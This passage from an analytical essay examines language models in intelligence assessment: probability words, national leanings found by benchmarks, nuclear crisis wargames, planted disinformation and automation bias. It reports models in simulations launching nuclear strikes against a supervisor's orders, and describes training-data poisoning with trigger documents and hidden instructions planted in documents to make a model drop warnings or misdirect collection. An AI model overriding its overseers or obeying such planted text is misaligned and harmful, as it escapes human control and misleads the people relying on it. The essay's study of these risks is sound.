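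Judging likelihood is also harder when adversaries hide their plans, because a rule that works across hundreds of ordinary questions may then fail. Metaculus tells its own bots that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo, "since the world changes slowly most of the time". This advice is sound and works well in tournaments, but American estimators reasoned in a similar way about Cuba in September 1962, as did Israeli analysts in October 1973, and both were wrong. A state preparing a surprise attack tries to make the status quo look safe.

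### What models mean by "unlikely"

Readers can misunderstand even a good probability when a model expresses it as a word. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to assign probabilities to eleven expressions and compared the answers with those of human readers in 20 older studies. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did, but tended to assign them higher probabilities. "Possible" averaged about 51 per cent among models and 37 per cent among people.

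When a model writes "unlikely", the word may correspond to a higher probability than the reader assumes. The US intelligence directive ICD 203 defines "unlikely" as a 20 to 45 per cent chance, so a higher reading is not necessarily wrong for an intelligence analyst. But the word may still stand for one probability in the model's output, another in the directive and a third to the minister reading the assessment.

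Petridis and colleagues also tested whether models were self-consistent. They gave a model a number, asked for a matching word, and then asked in a separate query what number the word meant. GPT-5.5's answers differed from the original numbers by 4.5 points on average. GPT-5.4-nano's differed by 26.8, slightly worse than if it had answered 50 every time. An error of 4.5 points seldom matters inside a wide band such as "likely", but it could turn "almost no chance" into "very unlikely".

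Asking for an explanation made most models more consistent in their own answers but increased the differences between models. It also caused errors in a few. GPT-5.4-nano, for example, sometimes reversed the scale and rated "impossible" at 90 per cent.

Older work found larger gaps between models and people. Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024) reported in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* that GPT-4 differed from human readers on 12 of 17 expressions, with a median gap of 15 points for "likely". They also gave it samples of measurements and asked which phrase best described the chance of the next one falling in a certain range. GPT-4 did better than random guessing but was far from consistent. Neither study included ICD 203's table in the prompt, though an agency could easily do so.

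How a model interprets a probability word may depend more on context than on the word's dictionary meaning. Petridis and colleagues describe an experiment by Belem and others in which models gave the same probability word a higher number when they judged the accompanying statement to be true. People did this too, but much less. A model summarising a report that a coup is "unlikely" could therefore shift the source's estimate towards its own without changing the word.

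### A number with nothing behind it

A user can get several probabilities from a model for one judgment. The model can print a figure such as "70 per cent", and software can read the probability the model assigned to "yes" as its next word. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) treats these as separate quantities, because the model generates the printed figure as text like any other. Earlier research that Petridis and colleagues review found a persistent gap between the two, with the printed figure less reliable and more prone to overconfidence. In one study, models printed nearly maximum confidence whether they were right or wrong.

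Another check is to ask the model the same question repeatedly. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes a method that splits an answer into separate claims, compares each claim with the repeated answers, and checks whether the firmness of its wording matches how consistently those answers support it. If a model states flatly that a brigade moved in March, but half of its repeated answers say April, the wording is too firm.

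Judging a model's confidence by how often it repeats an answer works better for facts than for estimates. A forecaster who thinks an attack is 70 per cent likely but can answer only yes or no should say yes every time. A hundred yes answers from a model would therefore show that it consistently leans towards yes, without implying that an attack is certain. Asking for a probability a hundred times avoids this problem and shows how much the figure varies, but a consistent 70 per cent can still be badly calibrated.

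Models also tend to blur likelihood with confidence, partly because "confidence" has different meanings. In research on language models, it usually means the probability that an answer is right. ODNI uses it to mean the strength of the evidence and reasoning. An analyst who asks a model "How confident are you?" may get a second probability and mistake it for a judgment about the sources.

A policymaker cannot tell from a single probability how strong the evidence behind it is. A model might put the chance of a missile test at 60 per cent because a country has tested in six of the last ten springs. It might give the same figure because one untested agent reported an order to launch. One more report would probably change the first estimate only a little, but it could overturn the second.

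Kent's colleagues meant very different odds by "serious possibility", but each had made a judgment and could state it when asked. A model may write "likely" mainly because that word is common in similar sentences. A reader who follows ICD 203 will take the word to mean that somebody weighed the evidence and arrived at a probability of 55 to 80 per cent, even when nobody did.

If the analyst then asks for the reasoning, the model will give an explanation that may have had no part in producing the number but can still be persuasive. Petridis and colleagues summarise research by Steyvers and colleagues, which found that longer explanations raised people's confidence in a model's answers regardless of accuracy.

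### Should running probabilities replace reports?

In The Cipher Brief, practitioners propose abandoning the intelligence cycle and replacing periodic assessments with continuously updated ones. They compare this to a trading desk, where prices change all day. Analysts would define the questions, judge the sources and set the weights, and software would take in new material and update the predictions. Policymakers could ask for the latest estimate at any time, and analysts would no longer have to write filler in quiet weeks.

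The best argument for the plan is that the system would record each judgment as the analyst made it, so that nobody could soften it later, and score it once the outcome was known. Agencies badly need such a record. Mandel and Tetlock (2018) argue in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* that agencies adopted many of their standard methods on the authority of respected insiders, without testing whether the methods worked.

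Records make correction possible. Because the Canadian analysts were too cautious, Mandel and Barnes could improve their forecasts afterwards with a formula that pushes probabilities away from 50 per cent:

t = fᵃ / (fᵃ + (1 − f)ᵃ)

f is the original forecast and t is the corrected one. When a is 2.2, a forecast of 75 per cent becomes about 92 per cent. The correction reduced the typical gap between forecasts and event rates from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2. The officials in Friedman's study were overconfident, so the same formula would have made their forecasts worse. An agency therefore has to know its own record before using the formula. Two minutes of training significantly reduced overconfidence in that study.

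None of this requires hourly updates, and updating that often can mislead. Suppose the evidence supports 50 per cent all month, but a model's answers typically vary by 6 points from run to run. About one hourly reading in five would reach 55 per cent, the threshold for "likely", without any new evidence. Averaging 50 runs each hour would remove nearly all of these false movements, but it would not correct for circular reporting, such as ten outlets repeating the same rumour.

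Financial markets, on which the proposal is based, also overreact. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, traders shifted towards expecting the US central bank to stop raising interest rates. According to Good Judgment, superforecasters barely changed their forecasts and were right.

A trading desk also learns quickly whether its forecasts were right, but an agency judging a leader's intentions does not. The agency would have many accuracy scores for questions that resolve quickly, such as exchange rates, and managers could come to trust the system's forecasts about wars because it does well on those questions.

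The Cipher Brief's contributors concede that their design makes accuracy measurable without making analysts more accurate, and that they have yet to demonstrate it over a long track record. They also want people to keep making the judgments.

Continuously updated probabilities seem useful alongside written assessments, where a large change could prompt an analyst to reread the evidence. They are a poor replacement for those assessments, because a minister who sees a figure rise from 30 to 45 per cent overnight cannot tell from it whether a second source has come forward or the first has merely been repeated in another cable.

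## Do models lean towards certain countries or policies, and can outsiders plant such leanings?

A model can score well on average and still lean towards or against a particular country. Researchers look for such leanings by changing only the country named or the language of the question. The answers usually change, but a leaning that appears on one task often shrinks or reverses on another.

### Where a leaning comes from

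A model's leaning can come from its training text, the values that raters reward, deliberate choices by a developer or its government, or material that outsiders plant. Any of these can produce the same slanted sentence, so an analyst cannot tell from an answer which one caused the slant.

Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched two large collections of web text, of the kind developers use to train models, for state media, meaning outlets that a government owns, runs or heavily influences. State media supplied only about 0.2 per cent of the English pages in 2025, but 17.8 per cent of the Uyghur pages and 7.8 per cent of the Belarusian ones. More than half of the Uyghur and Belarusian state media pages came from outlets whose content a government controls. Agencies have most to gain from a model in languages that few of their analysts read, and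 in some of those languages a government wrote a good part of the text the model learned from.

The share of English-language state media pages that came from government-controlled outlets rose from 39 per cent in 2013 to 93 per cent in 2025. The latest jump happened mostly because independent broadcasters blocked the software that collects web pages. The researchers applied 2025 classifications to every year, and these count the US government's foreign broadcasters as controlled. Under the 2022 classifications, the share still rose, from 33 to 82 per cent.

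State-coordinated media in training data affects what models write. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found Chinese state-coordinated media in training collections and showed that further training on it made a model more favourable to the Chinese government. The paper also found that commercial models gave more positive answers about China's leaders and institutions when asked in Chinese than when asked in English.

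In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) attribute models' national leanings to the later stage of training, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and please raters. They compared seven small open models before and after that stage. Each model read about incidents between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft, and chose which side had acted more justifiably. Six of the seven were close to neutral beforehand. Afterwards, all three models from Western developers had moved against China, and three of the four Chinese models had moved towards it. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 went from roughly even odds to about 18 to 1 in China's favour. The other Chinese models ended near neutral or somewhat against China, so the developer's nationality alone does not reliably predict a model's leaning.

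The paper's title claims more than the experiment can support. Later training also uses data, including example answers, and the test cannot separate the effect of the raters' values from that of the examples or company policy. Bladon and Bent concede that the earlier versions may have had leanings that multiple-choice questions did not reveal. Both stages probably matter, with the initial training text supplying the associations and later training affecting which of them reach the user.

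Some leanings are deliberate. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* describes Chinese regulations that require companies to restrict politically sensitive content. Omissions are harder to notice than slanted sentences, because an analyst who asks such a model for reports of labour unrest and gets a short list cannot see what is missing. Developers elsewhere can steer their models too. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, which xAI blamed on an unauthorised change to the chatbot's standing instructions. Such a small change could alter every answer an agency receives, which is one reason the American dispute over suppliers centred on who controls a model.

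### Which countries should use force?

*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tests language models for foreign policy leanings. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published it with Scale AI, which sells data and testing services to AI developers and the US military. The test has 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances, with blanks for country names. Filling in the blanks produced 66,473 questions about what a state should do. The questions have no right answers, so the test only compares models with one another.

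In escalation scenarios with two options, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Qwen2 72B and the small Llama 3.1 8B recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time. None of the seven models recommended it that often to China, India or Russia. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o were generally the most restrained. When threatening force was added as a third option, many answers shifted to it from the two extremes, but Llama 3.1 8B still chose force 26 percentage points more often than a larger model in the same family.

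All seven models favoured some intervention in other countries' crises, though usually less for China and Russia. When the options were no intervention, a little or a lot, Qwen2 and both Llama models chose a lot about half the time, and GPT-4o recommended staying out in 28.6 per cent of cases. The differences between models were statistically significant only for escalation.

It is hard to know how an intelligence analyst should interpret a model's advice that China avoid using force. The model may give this advice because its training text describes China as cautious, or because raters disliked seeing an authoritarian government get help with an attack. In the first case, the model might also underestimate the chance of a Chinese attack. In the second, its advice would not be evidence of what China is likely to do.

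The same two organisations published a nuclear version, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), in August 2026. It tested eight newer American and Chinese models, asking every question five times and collecting about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Recommendations of nuclear use alone stayed below 2 per cent for every model.

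In the 2026 test, the models' advice varied greatly with which country they were advising, but the pattern differed from 2025. They recommended a nuclear option in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States, which had received some of the most forceful advice in the earlier test. The two results are hard to compare because one concerns nuclear force and the other conventional force, and the models had also changed. Leanings also varied by task. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, but it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models.

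The researchers rightly avoid calling the differences between countries bias, since states have different nuclear doctrines. In a follow-up sample, a quarter of the answers about China cited its pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. Some of the apparent aggression also reflects inconsistency. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the crisis questions, and 78 per cent of DeepSeek's nuclear recommendations came from questions to which it gave a non-nuclear answer on another run.

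### The same policy with a different backer

Analysts spend more time evaluating other governments' proposals than advising on war. In *Geopolitical alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) had four models score a shared customs platform and a shared system for reporting cyber incidents, both technical policies, from 0 to 100. Only the name of the foreign supporter changed.

| Model | United States | European Union | China | Russia |
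|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.5 | 78.6 | 66.6 | 63.2 |
| Claude Sonnet | 72.0 | 72.0 | 54.5 | 56.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.0 | 83.0 | 49.9 | 36.2 |
| DeepSeek | 85.2 | 83.5 | 84.8 | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek, when asked for a reason | 74.8 | 74.5 | 61.5 | 47.8 |

DeepSeek scored the four backers almost alike until the prompt asked for a short justification. It then gave China and Russia lower scores, as the American models had. The same request made Gemini less harsh towards both countries. Asking a model to explain itself, the obvious way to look for a leaning, therefore changed the scores here.

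A lower score can be justified, since a cyber platform backed by Moscow may well carry a risk that one backed by Brussels does not. Claude lowered its scores mostly for the cyber policy, which is consistent with a judgment about security. Gemini scored the customs platform 48.5 points lower when Russia supported it, which is harder to justify. In both cases, an analyst who asks for a score gets one number that combines the policy's merits with distrust of its backer. The experiment ran each combination only ten times, and the models are no longer current.

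### The same question in another language

The language of a question can shift a model's answer even when the countries and the facts stay the same. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) asked three current models in September 2026 how far they agreed with 20 statements about the war in Ukraine, half pro-Russian and half pro-Ukrainian. The models answered in 112 languages and leaned towards Ukraine in all of them. On a scale from −100 (full agreement with Ukraine's side) to 100 (full agreement with Russia's), the average was −70 in Ukrainian, −45 in Russian and −43 in Mandarin.

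The models' answers were more pro-Ukrainian in the national languages of countries that gave Ukraine more aid relative to the size of their economies (a correlation of −0.71). Chupilkin suggests that wartime propaganda may have entered the training text, but did not trace any. Poor understanding of some languages could also explain part of the result. The least pro-Ukrainian answers were in Sango, a language spoken in the Central African Republic that has little text online. A model that barely understands a statement may give an answer near the middle of the scale, which would look like a shift towards Russia on this measure.

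Those statements mostly concern blame and justice. Christoph Steinert and Daniel Kazenwadel tested a factual question, asking an early version of ChatGPT how many people had died in particular air strikes in the Israeli-Palestinian and Turkish-Kurdish conflicts. Its estimates were about a third lower when they asked in the attacker's language than when they asked in the language of the people attacked. The model is long obsolete, but an agency could easily repeat the test on the one it uses now.

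Telling a model the user's nationality seems to matter less. *Poli-Bias* (2026) found that this changed answers about international conflicts a good deal, but some moved towards the user's country and others away from it. The net shift towards the user's country was slight, and it was statistically significant for only one model.

### Crisis games

The most alarming results come from simulations in which models play governments. In a 2024 experiment by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, five models each controlled eight invented nations in scenarios that began with peace, an invasion or a cyberattack. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that every model escalated at first, without a predictable pattern. Violent and nuclear actions were rare. Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated US–China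 crisis. They found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts and that changes to the scenario strongly affected the models' behavior. The models in both studies are now several generations old, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study of 12 newer models in which better reasoning did not remove the danger. Some of those models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

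In *AI Arms and Influence* (February 2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a more elaborate game in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers through 21 crises. On each turn a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and three games ended in all-out nuclear war. No model ever chose any of the eight kinds of concession available, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender.

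GPT-5.2 played much more aggressively when it faced a deadline. It lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models, mostly because it held back while its opponent escalated. When the scenario set a final turn, it won six of eight games and used nuclear weapons in every one. Someone who had tested it only without deadlines would have thought it was safely cautious.

The game's setup explains some of the aggression. Whichever side escalated further gained territory, and enough territory won the game. One of the two leaders' profiles described a dramatic, unpredictable risk-taker, and some scenarios warned that the opportunity might not come again. A model that escalated was therefore partly playing its role well. The models' styles persisted when Payne had them swap sides, so the differences between them are probably real, but 21 games are too few to measure those differences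 precisely.

The game also had random accidents, which sometimes raised a nuclear-level action by one to three steps. They caused two of the three all-out wars, both attributed to GPT-5.2. A critic on LessWrong argues in *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* that Claude was simply luckier. That is a fair point about all-out war, but even without the accidents, GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other.

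The language a model reasons in can affect its advice as much as a deadline does. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) had nine models advise a nuclear power that was already winning against an opponent unable to retaliate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a nuclear strike in 40 per cent of English runs and none of the Japanese ones. Five other models recommended one nearly every time in any language. Adding a harmless-looking instruction to write all the analysis in English raised Claude Sonnet's rate from 40 to 93 per cent, while an instruction to write it in Japanese left the rate at 37 per cent.

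Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who study nuclear crises with wargames, replied to Payne in April 2026. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026), they argue that games between models provide data about models but little evidence of how people would behave. They also suggest that the models escalate because the classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, with far less on backing down. Governments add to this by exaggerating their willingness to use nuclear weapons, since deterrence depends on being believed, and keeping their doubts private. This explanation is plausible but untested. If it is right, a model may take an adversary's public threats more literally than a well-informed official would, which would distort intelligence estimates as well as games.

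### What a game can show about real advice

These experiments suggest that when a government asks a model for military options, the advice may change because of a deadline or a sentence about language, for no good strategic reason. A model can omit concessions as easily as it can recommend attacks, so its list of options may also lack a way to de-escalate. The experiments do not show how often either problem would occur with real documents, a neutral question and officials who can object.

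They show even less about estimates. A model told to play a leader and win chooses moves that serve that goal. An analyst who asks how likely a particular leader is to attack wants the model to weigh reports about a person who may be frightened, badly informed or short of money. If somebody presents the role-played moves as an estimate, the forecast will rest on the role the model was given rather than on reports about the leader.

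Forecasting was the closest thing to intelligence work in Payne's games, and the models' mistakes resembled those of human analysts. With one turn left in a game it was winning, Claude took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weak resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won. Gemini noted that an opponent's repeated false alarms might conceal a real strike but still forecast something milder, much as Israeli analysts explained away the build-up of 1973. GPT-5.2 interpreted Claude's habit of going further than it had announced as incompetence, apparently without considering that it might be deliberate. American estimators made a similar mistake, mirror imaging, over Cuba in 1962. The models were predicting other models, so the forecasts don't show how well a model would predict a human leader.

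### Deception aimed at machines

Adversaries plant some of the material that intelligence services collect. In 1944 the Allies used double agents, false radio traffic and dummy equipment to persuade German intelligence that the main landing in France would come near Calais. They had to guess how German analysts would react to each piece. If an intelligence service relies on a commercial language model, an adversary can buy access to the same model and test how it responds to false material.

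The best-known attempt to influence models through the open web is a pro-Russian network called Pravda, or Portal Kombat, which the French agency VIGINUM exposed in February 2024. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a European language model, reports that later investigations found the network had more than 190 websites and published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently to fill training data rather than attract readers. The company NewsGuard then tested ten leading chatbots and found that they repeated the network's false stories in about a third of their answers.

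Other researchers dispute how much the network matters. Maxim Alyukov and colleagues audited four chatbots in 2025 and found that only 5 per cent of the answers repeated false claims, while 8 per cent referred to the network's sites. These references appeared mainly where reliable sources had published little on the subject. The two audits' results differ partly because NewsGuard chose stories it knew the network was spreading, and some of its prompts assumed the stories were true or asked for help spreading them. Both audits used models that developers have since replaced.

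The lower figure is probably closer to the truth for ordinary users. But the finding about thin coverage is worrying for intelligence analysts, because they often ask about small towns, minor commanders and events that no reputable newspaper has reported. On such subjects, a deceiver would have little or no press coverage to outweigh.

Propaganda can also reach a model through a search tool, even if it wasn't in the training text. When Li and colleagues gave models a country's state media to answer from, the answers on territorial disputes moved towards that country's claims. English-language outlets aimed at foreigners had the strongest effect. Blocking such articles would be a loss, because an analyst may want them to learn a government's official position. The model has to attribute the claims in them to that government, and an analyst can check whether it did.

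Poisoned training data is a more targeted danger. An attacker plants documents that teach a model to change its behaviour when it meets a particular trigger. In October 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 documents were enough to do this, both in a small model and in one more than 20 times larger. Many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training text, which for a large model would be an enormous amount. But the documents in the study only made the models produce gibberish. Nobody has shown publicly that so few documents could make a leading model favour one country in its assessments, and developers' later training might remove such an effect.

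Outsiders can also hide instructions in a document that they expect a model to read. Because the document becomes part of the prompt, the model may follow these instructions as though they came from the user. In July 2025, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei found 17 research papers with hidden instructions for AI reviewers, including some to write only positive reviews. In December 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that it may never be possible to prevent such attacks completely.

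Outsiders can't log in to a closed, classified network, but their text can still reach a model inside it. Intelligence agencies collect adversaries' emails, files and messages, and any of these could contain an instruction meant for a machine. Such an instruction could make a model that only writes summaries drop a paragraph or understate a threat. It could do more harm through an agent that sends requests to collectors, by steering satellites away from a site. There is no publicly confirmed case of either in an intelligence agency, though a successful one would be unlikely to become public.

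Developers can remove some planted material before training. TildeOpen's developers filtered out known disinformation sites and sites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network. Few European agencies would object, but by choosing which sites to exclude, a developer also shapes what the model learns.

### Errors that point the same way

Individual analysts have leanings too, and an organisation can live with them if they differ. Suppose that nine allied services each estimate the chance of an attack. Each is typically 15 percentage points off for reasons of its own, and each also uses a model that puts the chance 10 points too low. The typical error of their average is:

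√(b² + s²/n)

Here b is the shared error, s is the individual error and n is the number of services. Averaging would reduce the typical error to 5 points if there were no shared error, but the shared error keeps it at about 11. Adding another 91 services would reduce it only to just over 10. The services' agreement would also look like strong evidence to a minister deciding whether to mobilise.

Buying from several companies does not remove a leaning that their models share. GPT-5, Claude and Gemini all marked down the policies backed by China and Russia. In the 112-language test, the three models also ranked countries similarly, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.76. Allied services are likely to share leanings too, since many buy American models and exchange finished assessments.

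A shared leaning is also a better target for deception than one analyst's gullibility, which is useful only until that analyst changes jobs. A deceiver who finds that a model discounts a certain kind of warning can exploit the weakness in every office that uses the model.

### Can an agency measure and correct a leaning?

An agency can test a model for leanings, or for sensitivity to wording, far more thoroughly than it can test its staff. It can swap the countries in a report and run both versions thousands of times. Bladon and Bent also reversed the order of the names, and asked both which side had acted more justifiably and which had acted less justifiably. A real preference should produce opposite answers to the two questions. Only 31 of their 79 scenarios passed this check reliably, so they based their main results on those.

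None of the country tests described here gave the same questions to working intelligence analysts. School, newspapers and colleagues shape an American analyst's view of Russia, and nobody knows whether that view is further from the truth than a model's. The results justify testing models but don't show that models are more biased than the people who use them.

Correcting a leaning is harder than finding one, because the agency has to decide what an unbiased answer would be. Treating all governments alike would be wrong if some lie more than others. A better standard is how often each government's past statements proved true. Suppose later evidence settled 100 past denials by each of two governments, and 60 of Country A's were true but only 30 of Country B's. A model that gives A's denials a 60 per cent chance of being true and B's a 30 per cent chance has learned a useful difference. If it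 gives A's denials a 90 per cent chance, the extra 30 points are a leaning, and the agency can adjust for them or ask for a fix.

Such records exist for denials and troop movements but not for nuclear war. Where there is no record, someone has to choose the target by judgment, and an official who wants softer assessments of a friendly government could get them by calling the change a correction. Jensen and colleagues see an opportunity in shaping a model's preferences through training and instructions, and suggest adjusting models to fit an institution's doctrine. Scale AI, which employs some of them, sells that kind of work. The suggestion may be sensible for a planning staff, but an intelligence agency that trained its model to share the government's outlook would introduce the politicisation that ICD 203 is meant to prevent.

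## Do people notice when the model is wrong?

Agencies count on their staff to catch a language model's mistakes. Long before language models existed, psychologists studied how well people check machines, often using cockpit instruments. They found that people sometimes accept a machine's errors and sometimes reject its correct advice.

### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias means giving a machine's output more weight than it deserves. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had people watch a set of gauges during a simulated flight. Some also had a computer that monitored the gauges and recommended actions. The computer was highly reliable but not perfect, while the gauges were always right. When the computer failed to announce an event, the people using it missed the event 41 per cent of the time. People without a computer missed the same events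 3 per cent of the time. When the computer recommended the wrong action, many people took it, even though it contradicted their training and the gauges.

People make an error of omission when they miss something because the machine did not flag it, such as a troop movement that a model left out of its summary. Following a machine's incorrect output is an error of commission, which the American analyst made by passing on a chatbot's false claim about a Chinese ship's cargo. Errors of omission are harder to investigate afterwards because there is no false sentence to find.

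In a 2010 review of research on automation bias, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that attention plays a central part. People with several tasks stop looking at the one a machine seems to be handling. They found the bias in both experts and novices, and in both teams and individuals, and concluded that training and instructions could not prevent it.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, which means giving a machine's output less weight than its accuracy justifies. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey showed that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes in its forecasts became less willing to use it, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. An analyst who finds a cable that the model invented in one summary may disregard an accurate warning in the next.

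Following wrong advice shows bias only if people had some way to tell that it was wrong, as they did in the experiment with the gauges. If a model is right nine times in ten and an analyst has no other evidence, following it is sensible, even though it will lead to a mistake one time in ten.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot missile batteries shot down two coalition aircraft. On 23 March a Patriot system classified a British Tornado returning from a mission as a missile, and the battery shot it down, killing both crew. On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

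*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) explains how the Army had prepared its Patriot operators to trust the system. A Patriot battery tracks objects by radar, identifies them and guides missiles towards those it classifies as threats. In automatic mode, it fires unless a person stops it. In semi-automatic mode, it still identifies the threats, but a person decides whether to fire.

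Army guidance from 2002 made automatic mode the default, because a crew facing a ballistic missile has very little time to decide. Training consisted largely of rote drills, and the system had a good reputation from the 1991 Gulf War. Operators learned to favour "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". In some of the 2003 incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode, so a person looked at the system's incorrect identification and confirmed the attack.

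The operators' trust was only one cause. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found a chain of human and machine failures and also criticised the system's displays, software and operating rules. But human approval was supposed to break such a chain and didn't.

Teaching people to be sceptical of a machine does not ensure that they will doubt it at the right moment. The US Navy trained its crews to rely more on their own judgment when using Aegis, a similar system for defending ships. In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian boats in the Persian Gulf, and its crew had warnings of an attack that weekend. Aegis correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing after take-off, but the crew reported a descending military aircraft. They shot down the plane, Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people.

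Intelligence analysts usually have more time than missile crews, but a large workload can remove much of that advantage. An analyst with an hour to check a summary of 400 cables has nine seconds for each cable.

### Aircraft, cadets and air strikes

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, a task much like a Patriot operator's. In each of ten rounds, participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then usually received an adviser's identification, after which they could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether they described the adviser as an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as well tested or still in training. They also randomly varied whether its advice was right.

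People changed their answers after 23 per cent of the recommendations. When the advice came from AI, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that greater knowledge corrects this.

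The rise at the lower end is based on data from many people, but the fall at the upper end is less certain because few people were near the top of the scale. Only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. Also, people who changed their answers were relying on advice, which is a mistake only when the advice is wrong.

The follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), looked directly at mistakes. It gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the original survey who were also 25 or under and had attended university. The comparison used only the easier rounds, in which people could check the AI's advice against the picture.

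| Measure | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft identified correctly in practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
| Trials in which the person switched to a wrong AI answer | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| The same, counting only trials with wrong AI advice (estimated) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Trials in which the AI was right and the person did not switch | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to adopt the AI's mistakes. The estimates in the third row adjust for differences in age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, so the cadets' greater skill at recognising aircraft does not seem to fully explain this.

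Kahn and colleagues call the last row algorithm aversion and conclude that it was far more common than automation bias. Their numbers do not support this conclusion very well. The 702 members of the public each had five easy rounds, and about 45 per cent of those rounds included AI advice, which makes roughly 1,580 trials with advice. The table covers 1,592 trials, so it apparently includes nearly every trial with advice, even those in which the AI agreed with the person. Someone who had already given the right answer had nothing to change, but would still count as having rejected good advice.

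The experiment also cannot show that West Point's training made the difference. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after millions of people had begun using chatbots. Fewer than half of the invited cadets volunteered. Horowitz said in Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". Still, the result is some evidence against the 2010 review's pessimism about training.

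The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as well tested. Giving more weight to a well-tested adviser is normally sensible, but here the label was uninformative because every adviser was equally likely to be wrong. A model's good reputation could mislead analysts in the same way if the model earned it on other kinds of question.

Neither study tested errors of omission, because everyone who could revise an answer had already received advice. The cadets' results therefore do not show how well analysts would notice that a summary had left out a warning.

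*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, found more distrust than trust of AI among serving soldiers. The study ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, using a replica of an AI system that recommends military targets. Its abstract, reproduced in Bruce Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion.

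Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, describes a study in which participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI system. The difference was largest when a strike was likely to harm many civilians, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. He found no evidence of automation bias but stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

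People can approve fewer of an AI system's targets without recognising which ones are bad. Someone who rejected a random third of its recommendations would look sceptical but would reject good and bad ones at the same rate. The extra detail may have helped people judge each strike on its merits, as the abstract suggests, or it may only have made the system more persuasive.

People may behave differently in a real war, when they are tired and their commanders want results. In 2024 journalists reported that Israeli officers spent only seconds approving targets suggested by an AI system called Lavender. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin think those reports were probably wrong and that the way the system was used reflected the level of certainty commanders had decided to accept. If so, the standard the commanders set mattered more than any individual's trust in the system.

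Expertise may also make people reluctant to use good advice. In a study of people working with an AI agent, the National Intelligence University (2023), which trains American intelligence staff, found that self-described non-experts were more likely to accept the agent's recommendations. Experienced professionals were more accurate when the recommendations were easier to explain, but self-described experts still engaged only reluctantly with the more sophisticated algorithms. The recommendations were about user interface settings, a very different task from judging a foreign government's intentions. Still, the result suggests that new analysts could accept too much advice while senior analysts in the same office accept too little.

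### From an alert to a page of prose

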